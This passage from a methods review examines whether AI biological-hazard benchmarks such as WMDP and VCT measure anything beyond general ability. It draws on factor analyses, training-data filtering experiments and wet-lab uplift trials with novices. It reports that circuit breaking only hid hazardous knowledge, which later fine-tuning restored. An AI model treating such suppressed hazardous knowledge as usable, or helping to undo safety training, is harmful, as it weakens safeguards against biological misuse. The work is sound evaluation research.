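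In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and identified three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) that together explained 82% of the variance. The sample was very small for this method, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly (0.70 on an index where researchers usually want at least 0.90). The models also date from 2020 to early 2023, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

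Larger studies have mostly found one dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which explained 75% of the total variance, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In people, the general factor usually explains 40% to 50%.

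A test can still measure something largely separate from the general factor. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models visual pattern puzzles, and the scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They correlated at 0.87 with ARC-AGI 2, another test of abstract visual reasoning. This is weak evidence because only six models had scores on both the puzzles and ARC-AGI 2, but the developer of a hazard test meant to measure a distinct capability would hope for the same pattern, a low correlation with general ability and a high correlation with other tests of that capability.

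### Whether the general factor is weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) argues that AI models are becoming more specialised. He used principal component analysis, which is similar to factor analysis but doesn't separate shared variance from measurement error, on four benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics and programming. The main component explained 92% of the variance among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among seven from the next six months, and 64% among four released after that.

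Four models are too few to establish a decline. They were also all strong models, and a narrow range of ability lowers correlations. When Krakauer added the models one by one to a growing group, the main component always explained more than 90% of the variance. Parallel analysis of Zhu's July 2026 data, which cover many more models, still supports one factor. That factor may be weakening slowly, but the studies use different benchmarks, so comparing their percentages can't establish a trend.

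Krakauer also subtracted the main component from the scores of 19 models on five benchmarks. Seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he takes this as a sign of specialisation beneath the general factor. But the average follows almost entirely from his method. He built the component from the same five benchmarks, which contributed almost equally to it, so each model's remaining scores must sum to nearly zero. With five benchmarks, this forces the average correlation to about −1/(5 − 1), or −0.25. Evaluators who want to remove general ability from hazard scores should therefore leave the hazard tests out of the index of general ability.

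Zhu tried a different approach, which hazard testers could copy. Four of the 12 benchmarks measure economically useful work, and they did not form a separate factor. Zhu then withheld each of these four in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11 benchmarks, using either one general factor or three factors. With linear methods, using three factors instead of one reduced the squared error by 0.037, on a scale where the variance of the scores is 1. With methods based on decision trees, the single factor predicted better. Three factors also improved the linear predictions for the other eight benchmarks, so the extra information was not specific to economic work.

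An evaluator could predict VCT scores from an index of general ability alone, and then from the index plus another virology test. If adding the virology test does not improve the predictions, the agreement between the two tests probably reflects general ability.

### WMDP and the charge of safetywashing

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) were the first to raise this concern about a wide range of AI safety benchmarks, in *Safetywashing*. The title refers to presenting an ordinary improvement in ability as progress on safety. They combined 12 general benchmarks into a capabilities score for each of 26 chat models, then correlated that score with the models' results on safety benchmarks. About half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked general ability.

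WMDP was among the benchmarks most strongly correlated with the capabilities score, at −0.875 for biology, −0.811 for chemistry and −0.860 for cyber security. The correlations are negative because Ren and colleagues reversed the scores so that higher always meant safer. More capable models answered more WMDP questions correctly. WMDP scores were about as strongly correlated with the amount of computation used in training, at −0.911, −0.830 and −0.857.

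Ren and colleagues called two other tests, GPQA and QuALITY, redundant as measures of safety when they correlated with general ability at 0.777 and 0.888. They warned of the jangle fallacy, which is assuming that two constructs differ because they have different names. Yet they judged that tests of weapons knowledge, such as WMDP, were generally not prone to safetywashing, because a more capable model gets a worse safety score on WMDP. A developer therefore cannot present the gain in capability as safety progress.

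That answers the question about safetywashing, but it doesn't show that WMDP measures hazardous knowledge in particular. WMDP is as redundant as GPQA by the standard applied to GPQA. The figures may be higher than they would be among today's leading models, because the sample ranged from a half-billion-parameter model to much larger ones such as Mixtral 8x22B.

Later studies found the general factor in much larger samples. Desai and colleagues showed that shared formats can increase the correlations. Researchers have also tried to work out what the general factor is.

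### Model size as an explanation

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in benchmark scores largely reflects model size. In an ordinary factor analysis of 4,395 open models on 19 reasoning and language tasks, one factor accounted for 72% of the shared variance, and the models' parameter counts explained 47% of the variation in their scores on it.

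Kearns's alternative treats size as a cause of a model's abilities and not as an ability itself. Each ability has a part that grows with size and a remainder:

$$\text{ability} = w \log(\text{number of parameters}) + \text{remainder}$$

The abilities then determine the task scores, apart from error. Kearns also replaced the usual straight-line relation with an S-shaped curve, because accuracy on multiple-choice questions starts near the guessing rate and levels off near 100%. In this model, three factors replaced the single large one, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance.

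However, size probably did not split the factor. When Kearns used the S-shaped curve without size, he got almost the same result (41%, 37% and 14%). Removing the effect of size from each task lowered the average correlation only from 0.64 to 0.48. Size explains part of the general factor, but models of the same size still differ in ways that affect most tasks, perhaps because of their training data.

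To test how well the estimated abilities carried over to new tasks, Kearns withheld each task in turn. He used the lowest-scoring 80% of models on that task to predict the results of the top 20%.

| Basis for the prediction | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Kearns's model | 1.156 |
| Principal components of the other tasks | 1.473 |
| Model size alone | 3.561 |

Kearns's model did better than principal components on 12 of the 19 tasks, but the difference in average error was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one task about when a person could have done something. Size alone predicted much worse than either method based on the other task scores, so those scores contain a good deal of information about ability that size does not.

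Developers of leading models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates instead. Release dates explained about half of the differences in the general factor, and adjusting for them lowered the factor's share of the shared variance from 74.5% to 59.6%. Newer models benefit from better data and training methods as well as more computation, so this adjustment also removes real progress.

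Even if model size caused all of the general factor, larger models could still be more capable and more dangerous. Kearns's argument matters more for interpreting correlations between hazard tests, since two tests may correlate only because larger models do better on both.

### Removing general ability from a correlation

A partial correlation measures how closely two tests agree among models with the same level of general ability. If $x$ and $y$ are hazard tests and $g$ is a general index, it is

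$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xg}\,r_{yg}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xg}^2)(1-r_{yg}^2)}}$$

Suppose that two virology tests correlate at 0.90 with each other and that each correlates at 0.92 with the index. General ability alone would make them correlate at 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.846. The remainder is

$$r_{xy \cdot g} = \frac{0.90 - 0.846}{1 - 0.846} \approx 0.35$$

General ability accounts for about 85% of the variance in each of the two virology tests, and the tests share only about another 5%. Among equally capable models, those that do better on one test therefore tend to do only somewhat better on the other.

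That 5% might be knowledge of virology, but it could also come from a shared format or from ordinary biology. It is also hard to measure, because with 43 independent models the 95% interval for the partial correlation would run from 0.05 to 0.59. The partial correlation is sensitive to small changes in the original figures, and would fall to 0.02 if the two tests correlated at 0.85 instead of 0.90.

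Measurement error can raise or lower the partial correlation. If each virology test has a reliability of 0.90, the highest correlation an evaluator should expect between them is 0.90. The partial correlation of 0.35 would then be compatible with complete agreement on whatever the tests measure beyond general ability, because most of the remaining variance would be error. An imprecise index of general ability raises the partial correlation because it doesn't remove all of the general ability. If the index has a reliability of 0.95, correcting for that alone lowers the partial correlation from 0.35 to 0.08. An evaluator should therefore report the reliabilities and not rely on a single adjusted figure.

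### When the adjustment removes part of the hazard

Removing general ability from a hazard score is a mistake if that ability is part of what makes a model dangerous. A novice with a failed virology experiment would benefit from a model's general skill at comparing explanations and planning tests as much as from its knowledge of viruses.

Suppose an index of general ability predicts that a weak model will score 20% on a virology test and a strong one 70%, but the models actually score 30% and 65%. After subtracting the predicted scores, the weak model is 10 points above its prediction and the strong model is 5 points below. The weak model therefore looks more hazardous, although the strong one answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

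Adjusting for a general-ability index that includes biology benchmarks removes ordinary biological knowledge that an attacker might need. If the index has no biology benchmarks, that knowledge stays in the adjusted score and can be mistaken for a specific hazard.

Some test makers try to separate hazardous capability from general ability by sorting the questions. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, has 3,773 knowledge questions on chemistry and biology, with separate scores for those more specific to hazards. On a subset of 138 questions about enabling knowledge, accuracy was up to 16.8 points lower than on the full set. *FUSE* treats this as evidence that general scientific proficiency overstates operational hazard knowledge. The drop suggests that a total score can overstate how well a model would answer those questions, but it does not show that they measure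 a separate ability, because they may be harder. If every model's score fell by about the same amount, the models' ranking on the subset would still reflect general ability.

### Whether a hazard test has to be distinct

On one view, a hazard test that only tracks general ability is redundant. Specialists have to write and protect its questions at considerable cost, but a cheap public index would rank the models in much the same way. Calling it a "virology test" would also mislead readers about what the score means. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (Federiakin, 2025) describes the corresponding rule for human tests, under which developers of a science literacy test must show that its results reflect science literacy and not general intelligence.

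The opposing view is that such a test is still a valid warning, because the risk depends on how much a model can do, not on whether its skill is distinct. If a model helps a novice through a difficult experiment, a resulting attack is just as harmful whether that help came from special knowledge of viruses or from general ability. Ren and colleagues' WMDP results partly support this view, since they found that more capable models tended to have more knowledge that could be misused.

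Even a largely redundant hazard test can give a developer information that the index cannot. Suppose hazard scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and correlate at 0.92 with the index. The typical error in predicting a model's hazard score from the index is then 20 × √(1 − 0.92²), or about 8 points. A model with a predicted score of 45% could plausibly score from 30% to 60%, so a developer with a limit of 50% would still have to run the test.

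A virology score is easier to interpret as a warning than a score on an unrelated test, because the questions concern relevant problems and virologists have answered them too. Correlation with general ability doesn't make the test a good warning, since a history exam might correlate just as strongly and nobody could say which history score should trigger biological safeguards. The warning view therefore depends on good coverage of the relevant problems and a fair comparison with experts.

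If a hazard test measures only general ability, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the test could miss a model of modest ability that someone has trained specifically on virology. This matters for the claim in the *Beam Model Technical Report* that Beam adds no material risk of biological weapons beyond that of existing open models. Comparing Beam's scores with those of open models is the right approach for that claim. The tests can show that Beam is no more capable overall even if they measure only general ability, but they must be sensitive to specialised biological skill to show that it has no unusual strength there.

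Which view is right depends on the decision:

| Decision | Must the test be distinct from general ability? | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a new model needs safeguards | No | Its score against a limit or against experts, with a margin of error |
| Whether a new open model adds to existing risk | Only if it may have specialised skills | Its score against those of models people can already download |
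| Which subjects the safeguards should cover | Yes | Differences between subjects that general ability does not explain |
| Whether filtering or removing hazardous knowledge worked | Yes | A lower hazard score with general scores about the same |
| Whether to pay for another hazard test | Yes | Better predictions of other hazard results than the general index gives |

Mythos 5.1's score of 0.58 on the VCT can therefore count as a reason for safeguards even if most of the score reflects general ability, because the model answered the questions far better than the experts did. But it is a poor reason to guard virology more closely than chemistry, because a model with that much general ability might do equally well on a comparable chemistry test.

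## Testing predictions that could fail

General ability raises scores on almost every benchmark, so many predictions about a hazard test would come true even if the test had nothing to do with the hazard. For example, the prediction that newer models will score higher than older ones should hold for a history exam as well as for a good virology test.

Meehl (1978), in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks*, used weather forecasts to show why a vague prediction is a weak test of a theory. If his theory of climate predicted rain at some time next April, and it rained, nobody would be impressed. Naming the seven days on which it would rain would be much riskier, and naming the amounts riskier still. Karl Popper, in a passage that *Heads I win, tails you lose?* quotes, admired the 1919 test of Einstein's theory of gravity for its riskiness, because the theory ruled out results that everybody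 before Einstein would have expected.

How much a result should change an evaluator's mind depends on how likely it was if the claim is true and how likely if it is false:

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim true})}{P(\text{result} \mid \text{claim false})}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an evaluator is 50% sure that a test measures virology troubleshooting and not just general ability. Newer models have a 97% chance of scoring higher if the test does measure troubleshooting, and a 95% chance if it measures only general ability. Seeing them score higher raises the evaluator's confidence to only 50.5%. If the evaluator instead tested a prediction with a 60% chance of coming true if the claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false, seeing it come true would raise that confidence from 50% to 92%.

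The weak prediction is still worth checking because its failure would be informative. For example, Claude Fable 5's score of 0% on Cybench was a sign of refusals.

### Why almost any prediction of a correlation succeeds

In psychology and sociology, everything correlates to some extent with everything else. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, called this the "crud factor" and attributed it to the many overlapping influences of genes and life history. In 1966 he and David Lykken compared 15 facts about 57,000 Minnesota high-school seniors, such as number of siblings, religion and whether they liked school. All 105 pairs were related to a statistically significant degree. Even trivial relations are significant in a sample that large, but Meehl thought many of these were far from trivial. He put the typical correlation between two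 scales on a widely used personality questionnaire at 0.35 to 0.40.

He then imagined psychologists who choose a theory, two variables and the predicted direction of their correlation at random. If the average correlation is 0.30 and each study compares two groups of 37 people, about one in three of these predictions will pass a significance test.

Predicting the direction of a correlation is even easier with AI benchmarks, because nearly all of them correlate positively with each other. If the true correlation between a virology test and a coding test is 0.79, the average that Zhu found, a study of ten independent models has a better than 80% chance of finding a significant positive correlation. With 30 models, it is almost certain to find one.

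Collecting more data makes a test harder to pass only if the prediction is precise. Meehl (1967) pointed out that a better experiment is a harder test for a theory in physics but usually an easier one for a theory in psychology, because physicists predict a definite value and psychologists often predict only that there will be a difference. Similarly, testing 300 models instead of 30 would make it easier to confirm a prediction of "a positive correlation", but it would be more likely to expose an error in a prediction that the correlation lies between 0.65 and 0.80.

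Meehl exempted pure experiments, in which the researcher imposes a change instead of relying on existing differences between people. Evaluators can run such experiments on models by changing their training text or tools.

### Riskier predictions for a hazard test

No theory of hazardous capability is precise enough to predict an exact score. Meehl recommended predicting ranges, orderings and patterns when exact values cannot be predicted. The table gives three such predictions for a virology test.

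| Prediction | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Removing virology papers from the training text lowers a model's virology score and leaves its other scores about the same | The virology score holds steady, or all the scores fall together |
| Models find groups of questions harder in the order that virologists fixed before testing | The scores fall in a different order |
| Web search raises scores on recall questions more than on troubleshooting questions | Both kinds of question gain equally, or troubleshooting questions gain more |

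To predict the order of difficulty, virologists might sort the questions into three groups by how much practical experience each requires. Three groups have six possible orders, so the scores would match the prediction one time in six even if experience had nothing to do with difficulty. With five groups, the chance is 1 in 120. The predicted order should also differ from the one expected under a rival explanation, such as that models mostly repeat what they have read and so do worst on topics with little published text. The virologists could therefore include questions on well-covered topics that still require bench experience, and predict that these will be hard.

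A correct prediction can fail when the groups of questions are small. With 25 questions in each group and true success rates of 80%, 60% and 40%, the scores would come out in the right order only about 85% of the time. Meehl compared a researcher who runs a study with a 60% chance of detecting a real effect to a chemist who draws test papers from a jar, knowing that 40% of them will give the wrong answer.

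The prediction about search assumes that a model can look up a fact more easily than the reason a particular experiment failed. Suppose a model scores 50% on both recall and troubleshooting questions without search, and 80% on recall and 55% on troubleshooting with it. The gains differ by 25 points, with a margin of error of roughly ±20 points if there are 50 questions of each kind.

This design is only partly an experiment. The evaluator decides whether the model can search, but the two kinds of question already differ in other ways. Meehl counted studies with this structure as correlational when the differences were between people, and the same worry applies to differences between questions. Recall questions might gain more from search because they are shorter or easier to turn into a query. The evaluator should match the two sets on length and on the model's score without search.

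### Removing biology from the training text

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with and without documents about hazardous biology, which is the best test so far of a prediction about training text. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of 6,178. The researchers removed all the flagged documents from the main stage of training. For a shorter final stage, they used a small classifier to restore some of them. They also repeated a little of the remaining text for the filtered model, so that both models trained on the same amount.

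| Test | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology, cleaned | 43.55% | 33.87% |
| WMDP biology, cleaned, after practice with the question format | 45.62% | 35.83% |
| WMDP biology, with the options scored separately | 36.34% | 26.77% |
| MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 45.70% | 44.74% |
| HellaSwag, a test of common sense about everyday situations | 55.22% | 55.84% |

On the cleaned set, which leaves out the 405 shortcut questions, the filtered model scored 9.7 points lower than the unfiltered model. The margin of error is about ±5 points, so the choice of questions probably doesn't explain the difference. The MMLU score fell by only 1.0 point, or by 0.1 in another of the paper's tables. Three other versions of the filter lowered the cleaned-set score to between 35% and 37%, although all the comparisons use the same unfiltered model.

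Filtering might also have removed biology quizzes, leaving the model with less training on multiple choice. To check this, the team trained both models on 98,764 more multiple-choice documents, also filtered for hazardous biology. Each model gained about two points on WMDP, and the gap between them stayed at almost ten. The extra training lowered both models' MMLU scores by two to three points, so it was not an ideal way to teach test-taking. But the filtered model also scored little more than the 25% expected from guessing when the options weren't shown, which unfamiliarity with multiple choice can hardly explain.

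The prediction was less risky than the result makes it look. The list of terms came from papers that WMDP's makers had collected, including those they had used to write the questions. Removing text that resembles a test's sources would probably lower scores on any test of specialised facts. O'Brien and colleagues also predicted that the filtered model would know significantly less hazardous biology and keep comparable general knowledge, but not how much less it would know. A riskier experiment would build the filter from a threat model and predict the size of the drop on a test written from different sources.

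MMLU's overall score is also insensitive to losses in biology, because only four of the 57 subjects are biological. If scores in those four had each fallen by 10 points and the rest had stayed the same, the average across subjects would have fallen by only 0.7 points. The stable average shows that filtering spared subjects such as law and history, but is weak evidence that filtering spared ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues scored school and college biology separately, and they claim no apparent loss only for abilities outside biology.

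Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that WMDP scores depend on specialised biological knowledge, because the researchers changed what the models could learn and the scores changed with it. It is not evidence about the ability to do harm, because nobody measured whether the unfiltered model would help a novice more than the filtered one. O'Brien and colleagues describe WMDP as a test of factual knowledge that does not evaluate biological risk directly.

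In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract first. A model that scores low because it lacks facts can therefore still use facts it is given, perhaps through a search tool. They note that an attacker with such a tool could also search without the model, which limits the extra danger. The result fits the recall half of the prediction about search, but the test was easy to pass because the instructions asked for questions that would be trivial with the abstract in view. The experiment also had no troubleshooting questions for comparison.

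The team's computing contract for all its training runs came to $476,000, but the models are public, so other test makers can give their own questions to the filtered and unfiltered versions at little cost. This would work for written questions of moderate difficulty. On the VCT, both models would probably score close to zero, so comparing them would not be informative.

### What a failed prediction leaves open

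If the filtered model had scored as well as the unfiltered one, WMDP might not measure biological knowledge. But the filter might also have missed the important documents, or the model might have learned the same facts from ordinary biology texts. A prediction follows from a theory $T$ only with the help of auxiliary assumptions $A$, such as that a test measures what it should, and the conditions of the experiment $C$:

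$$(T \land A \land C) \rightarrow O$$

If the predicted observation $O$ does not occur, at least one of the three is false, and logic alone cannot show which. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem. Meehl thought it was worse in psychology than in physics, where a well-tested theory usually explains how the instruments work. AI hazard testing is closer to psychology in this respect.

O'Brien and colleagues expected that training a model on false information about biological threats would suppress its knowledge of them more than filtering alone would. They had an AI model rewrite thousands of papers with errors and added the results to the final stage of training, but the filtered models' scores often rose. False information should not teach a model correct biology, so the researchers suspected that the rewritten papers had made the models better at exploiting cues in the questions,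 which would be a fault in the test. They also suspected that the papers had failed to give the models coherent false beliefs, which would be a fault in the experiment. Their results do not show how much each contributed.

A failure is more informative if the evaluator has already checked the other assumptions. Suppose that an evaluator is 70% sure that a test measures virology knowledge, 80% sure of each of two other assumptions and 95% sure that the experiment ran as planned. The chance that all four hold is only 43%. If the prediction fails, and would be equally likely to fail whichever of them was wrong, confidence in the test drops from 70% to

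$$\frac{0.70 - 0.43}{1 - 0.43} \approx 48\%$$

If earlier checks had raised the other three figures to 95%, 95% and 99%, the same failure would lower confidence in the test to 20%.

One assumption to check is that the knowledge has really gone. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its processing of hazardous text. Both lowered WMDP scores. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated Wikipedia text, circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Circuit breaking had apparently hidden the knowledge without removing it. An evaluator who relied on it to remove knowledge could easily misinterpret a virology score that did not fall.

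### Limiting excuses after the fact

After a failure, an evaluator can nearly always find some assumption to blame. Researchers in other fields limit this with preregistration, which means depositing their predictions and plan of analysis before they collect data. It is unclear whether anyone has preregistered a validation study of a hazard benchmark. A plan for one could have four parts:

1. Write down each prediction with its expected size and the result that would count as failure. The virology network's illustrative figures, a fall of at least 0.15 on the VCT and at most 0.02 on a history exam, have this form. If the plan is too sensitive to publish, deposit it with an auditor.
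2. Fix the analysis, including the models, questions, prompts, number of runs and treatment of refusals. If five independent ways of analysing the data each had a 10% chance of producing a false success, an evaluator who could choose among them afterwards would find at least one 41% of the time.
3. State the order in which to blame the conditions, the auxiliary assumptions, the benchmark and the theory, with a check for each.
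4. Accept an excuse only if it leads to a new prediction that succeeds. If the evaluator blames the filter, a search of the training text should turn up the documents it missed.

When a prediction fails, evaluators should check the test conditions first because this is easy to do. They can see from the records of a run, for instance, whether the model refused to answer. After that, Freiesleben would often doubt the benchmark before the theory, because benchmark designers are only beginning to adopt rigorous validation. Another reason to doubt the theory last is that changing it changes the meaning of the construct. This order suits reasoning tests better than hazard tests, because many of the relations predicted for hazard tests are guesses.

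For a hazard test, the explanation to consider first should therefore depend on how the prediction failed. If the virology score does not fall at all, and checks confirm that the model has lost the relevant knowledge, the most likely problem is the benchmark. If the score falls by 0.08 when the evaluator predicted 0.15, the predicted effect size is more likely to be wrong. The evaluator can revise it, but has to test the new figure on another model before counting it as support for the benchmark.

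Someone other than the developer should apply these rules. A developer that cites a low score as its reason for leaving safeguards off has an interest in blaming a failed prediction on something other than the benchmark, because if the benchmark is at fault, the low score is no longer good evidence that the model is safe.

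## Using laboratory studies with people as a substitute outcome

Removing biology papers from a model's training text can show whether a hazard benchmark measures biological knowledge, but not whether a novice could do anything with that knowledge. An uplift study can test this with a harmless laboratory task that needs some of the same skills as making a weapon. The result is the difference in success rates:

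$$\text{uplift} = p_{\text{with AI}} - p_{\text{without AI}}$$

Researchers use success at the harmless task as a substitute outcome, a result they can measure in place of the harm they cannot observe. One such task is producing adeno-associated virus (AAV), which is fairly safe to handle because it cannot reproduce on its own. People producing it have to keep human cells alive, assemble DNA and get it into the cells, as they would for some dangerous viruses.

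### What medicine asks of a substitute

Medical researchers use substitute outcomes when the outcome they care about is rare or slow to appear. They can measure a drug's effect on blood pressure in months, whereas counting strokes might take years. But a treatment can improve a marker that predicts illness without improving patients' health. In the late 1980s, American researchers tested drugs for irregular heartbeats on people who had survived a heart attack. Survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

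Researchers therefore look for evidence from many trials that treatments with a larger effect on the marker also have a larger effect on the real outcome. In vaccine research, markers used to estimate how well a vaccine protects people are called correlates of protection. Antibody levels are a typical example, and researchers check them against who later falls ill.

A hazard benchmark would need two relations of this kind. Its scores would have to track uplift in the laboratory, and laboratory uplift would have to track help with real attacks. Trials can test the first relation, but the second remains a matter of judgement.

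### SecureBio's ranking of evidence

SecureBio ranks evidence about AI and biological risk in four tiers. Theoretical arguments, such as reasoning from past weapons programmes, are at the bottom. Evaluations on a computer come next, followed by laboratory uplift studies. Actual incidents and near misses are at the top. Demonstrations, such as a single alarming conversation with a model, have no tier because SecureBio sees them as a way to communicate other evidence.

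In this ranking, a benchmark is like a test-tube study in drug development, which is cheaper and easier to repeat than a clinical trial but less realistic. SecureBio ranks laboratory trials above benchmarks, even though it builds benchmarks and so has an interest in defending them.

Benchmarks and laboratory trials differ less in cost than the ranking suggests. SecureBio puts a benchmark at tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large uplift study at millions, but METR (2026), written by a co-author of the main laboratory trial, gives that trial's cost as $1.9 million and estimates $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. The main saving comes from reusing a benchmark, because an evaluator can run an existing one on a new model in days, while a new trial needs new participants and many weeks.

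SecureBio therefore proposes looking for "correlates of uplift", benchmark results that track how much a model helps people in the laboratory. If researchers found some, they could use a few trials to support much more testing with cheap benchmarks.

### The Active Site trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. The nonprofit Active Site recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

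The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before they were randomly assigned to groups. The researchers told participants what to achieve but not how, and participants had to pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

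Three core tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling two rings of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing adeno-associated virus (AAV). The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid and measuring an amount of RNA. Before the trial began, the researchers registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | Difference in points (95% interval) | P |
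|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.759 |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.752 |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 0.192 |
| Measuring liquids | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 0.329 |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 0.290 |

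The P value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Only four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks, so luck in one or two cases could have changed which group did better.

The best evidence of a benefit comes from cell culture. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, counting people who never succeeded as taking until the end of the study. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it (P = 0.025). This is suggestive, but the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of comparisons, and excluding people with lower attendance after random assignment can make the groups less alike.

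Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group than of the other group completed the step. These 21 results depend on one another, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. Pooling all five tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

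The tasks were not equivalent to a real attempt because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project. The cloning task was also simpler than real cloning. Participants could choose which tasks to work on and had to succeed at cell culture before attempting virus production, so the results for single tasks partly reflect those choices and earlier successes.

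### Forecasts and the effects the trial could miss

While the trial was under way, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict its results (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

| Group | Median forecast with AI | Median forecast with the internet only |
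|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 16% | 8% |
| Virologists | 40% | 30% |
| All forecasters | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The trial quite clearly contradicts the overall forecast of 27% success with AI, because the AI group's success rate was 5.2%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 13%. It also counts against the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, since the interval for the difference ends at 6.9 points. But it does not rule out the predicted success ratio of 2.25 (27% with AI divided by 12% without), because the interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

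SecureBio warns that people may read a result as showing no risk when the study's design can't detect the risk. It made this point about uplift studies in general and regards this trial as the only one so far that is large enough, but the warning still partly applies here. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. They had also assumed that 58.5% of the internet group would succeed at cloning, but only 18% did.

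Because so few participants succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completing the core tasks, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.3%. An 80% chance of detecting that increase would require about 315 people in each group. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a doubling, which could still matter if many people attempted an attack.

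Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters what the trial implied about real outbreaks. Before seeing the results, the median forecaster put the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, at 0.3%. After the results, 26 of the 65 people who answered again lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them, and the median fell to 0.2%. If a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without it, the median forecast would be 0.7%. The forecasters evidently think laboratory uplift is relevant to harm but expect risk to rise much less than uplift does. Their forecasts are considered opinions, but they are the closest thing to data on how laboratory uplift relates to harm.

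### Smaller laboratory tests

A pilot study with only ten participants at Los Alamos National Laboratory had results more favourable to AI. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked employees with no laboratory experience to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. Three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 and the internet succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five with only the internet. If AI made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur by chance about 26% of the time.

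After a second attempt, the total with AI was four of five. The published total for the internet group is three of five, but the individual results described in the paper add up to two. Experts also helped people who got stuck, so the success rates do not show what novices can do alone. The pilot's observations are more useful. For example, an earlier version of ChatGPT that could handle video and speech gave volunteers instructions to press a red button that the equipment did not have.

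Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that each participant can attempt even after failing the previous one. This would have helped in the Active Site trial, where many people never got to try virus production. They also recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. That advice is riskier because if AI helps only a little, hardly anyone will succeed in either group.

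In ABC-Bench's laboratory check, a robot rather than a novice carried out the model's instructions. All three runs succeeded, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Liu and colleagues found that the model did better in the laboratory than in simulation. They think this was because the human assistant kept returning error messages until each script ran, whereas in simulation the model did not always check its own work. A benchmark score can therefore understate what a model achieves with ordinary feedback.

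This success is consistent with the novices' trouble with cloning, because the model used a supplier's kit and did not have to choose the DNA fragments or the method, and the robot handled the liquids. A robot could reduce the need for manual skill, but someone would still have to supply it and set it up.

### Why novices gained so much more on question sets

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (February 2026) tested the same generation of models on computer-based tasks and found a large benefit. Ten people without science backgrounds answered written questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming experience worked on longer design and coding tasks, and researchers randomly assigned each of them to one condition. Participants had up to 13 hours for some tasks.

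The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate across eight sets of biology tasks (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy itself rose from about 5% to over 17%, roughly three and a half times. On the VCT, the average score rose from 0.051 to 0.277, above the experts' 0.222. In the Active Site trial, the odds ratio was about 1.8 for cell culture and 0.8 for the three core tasks together.

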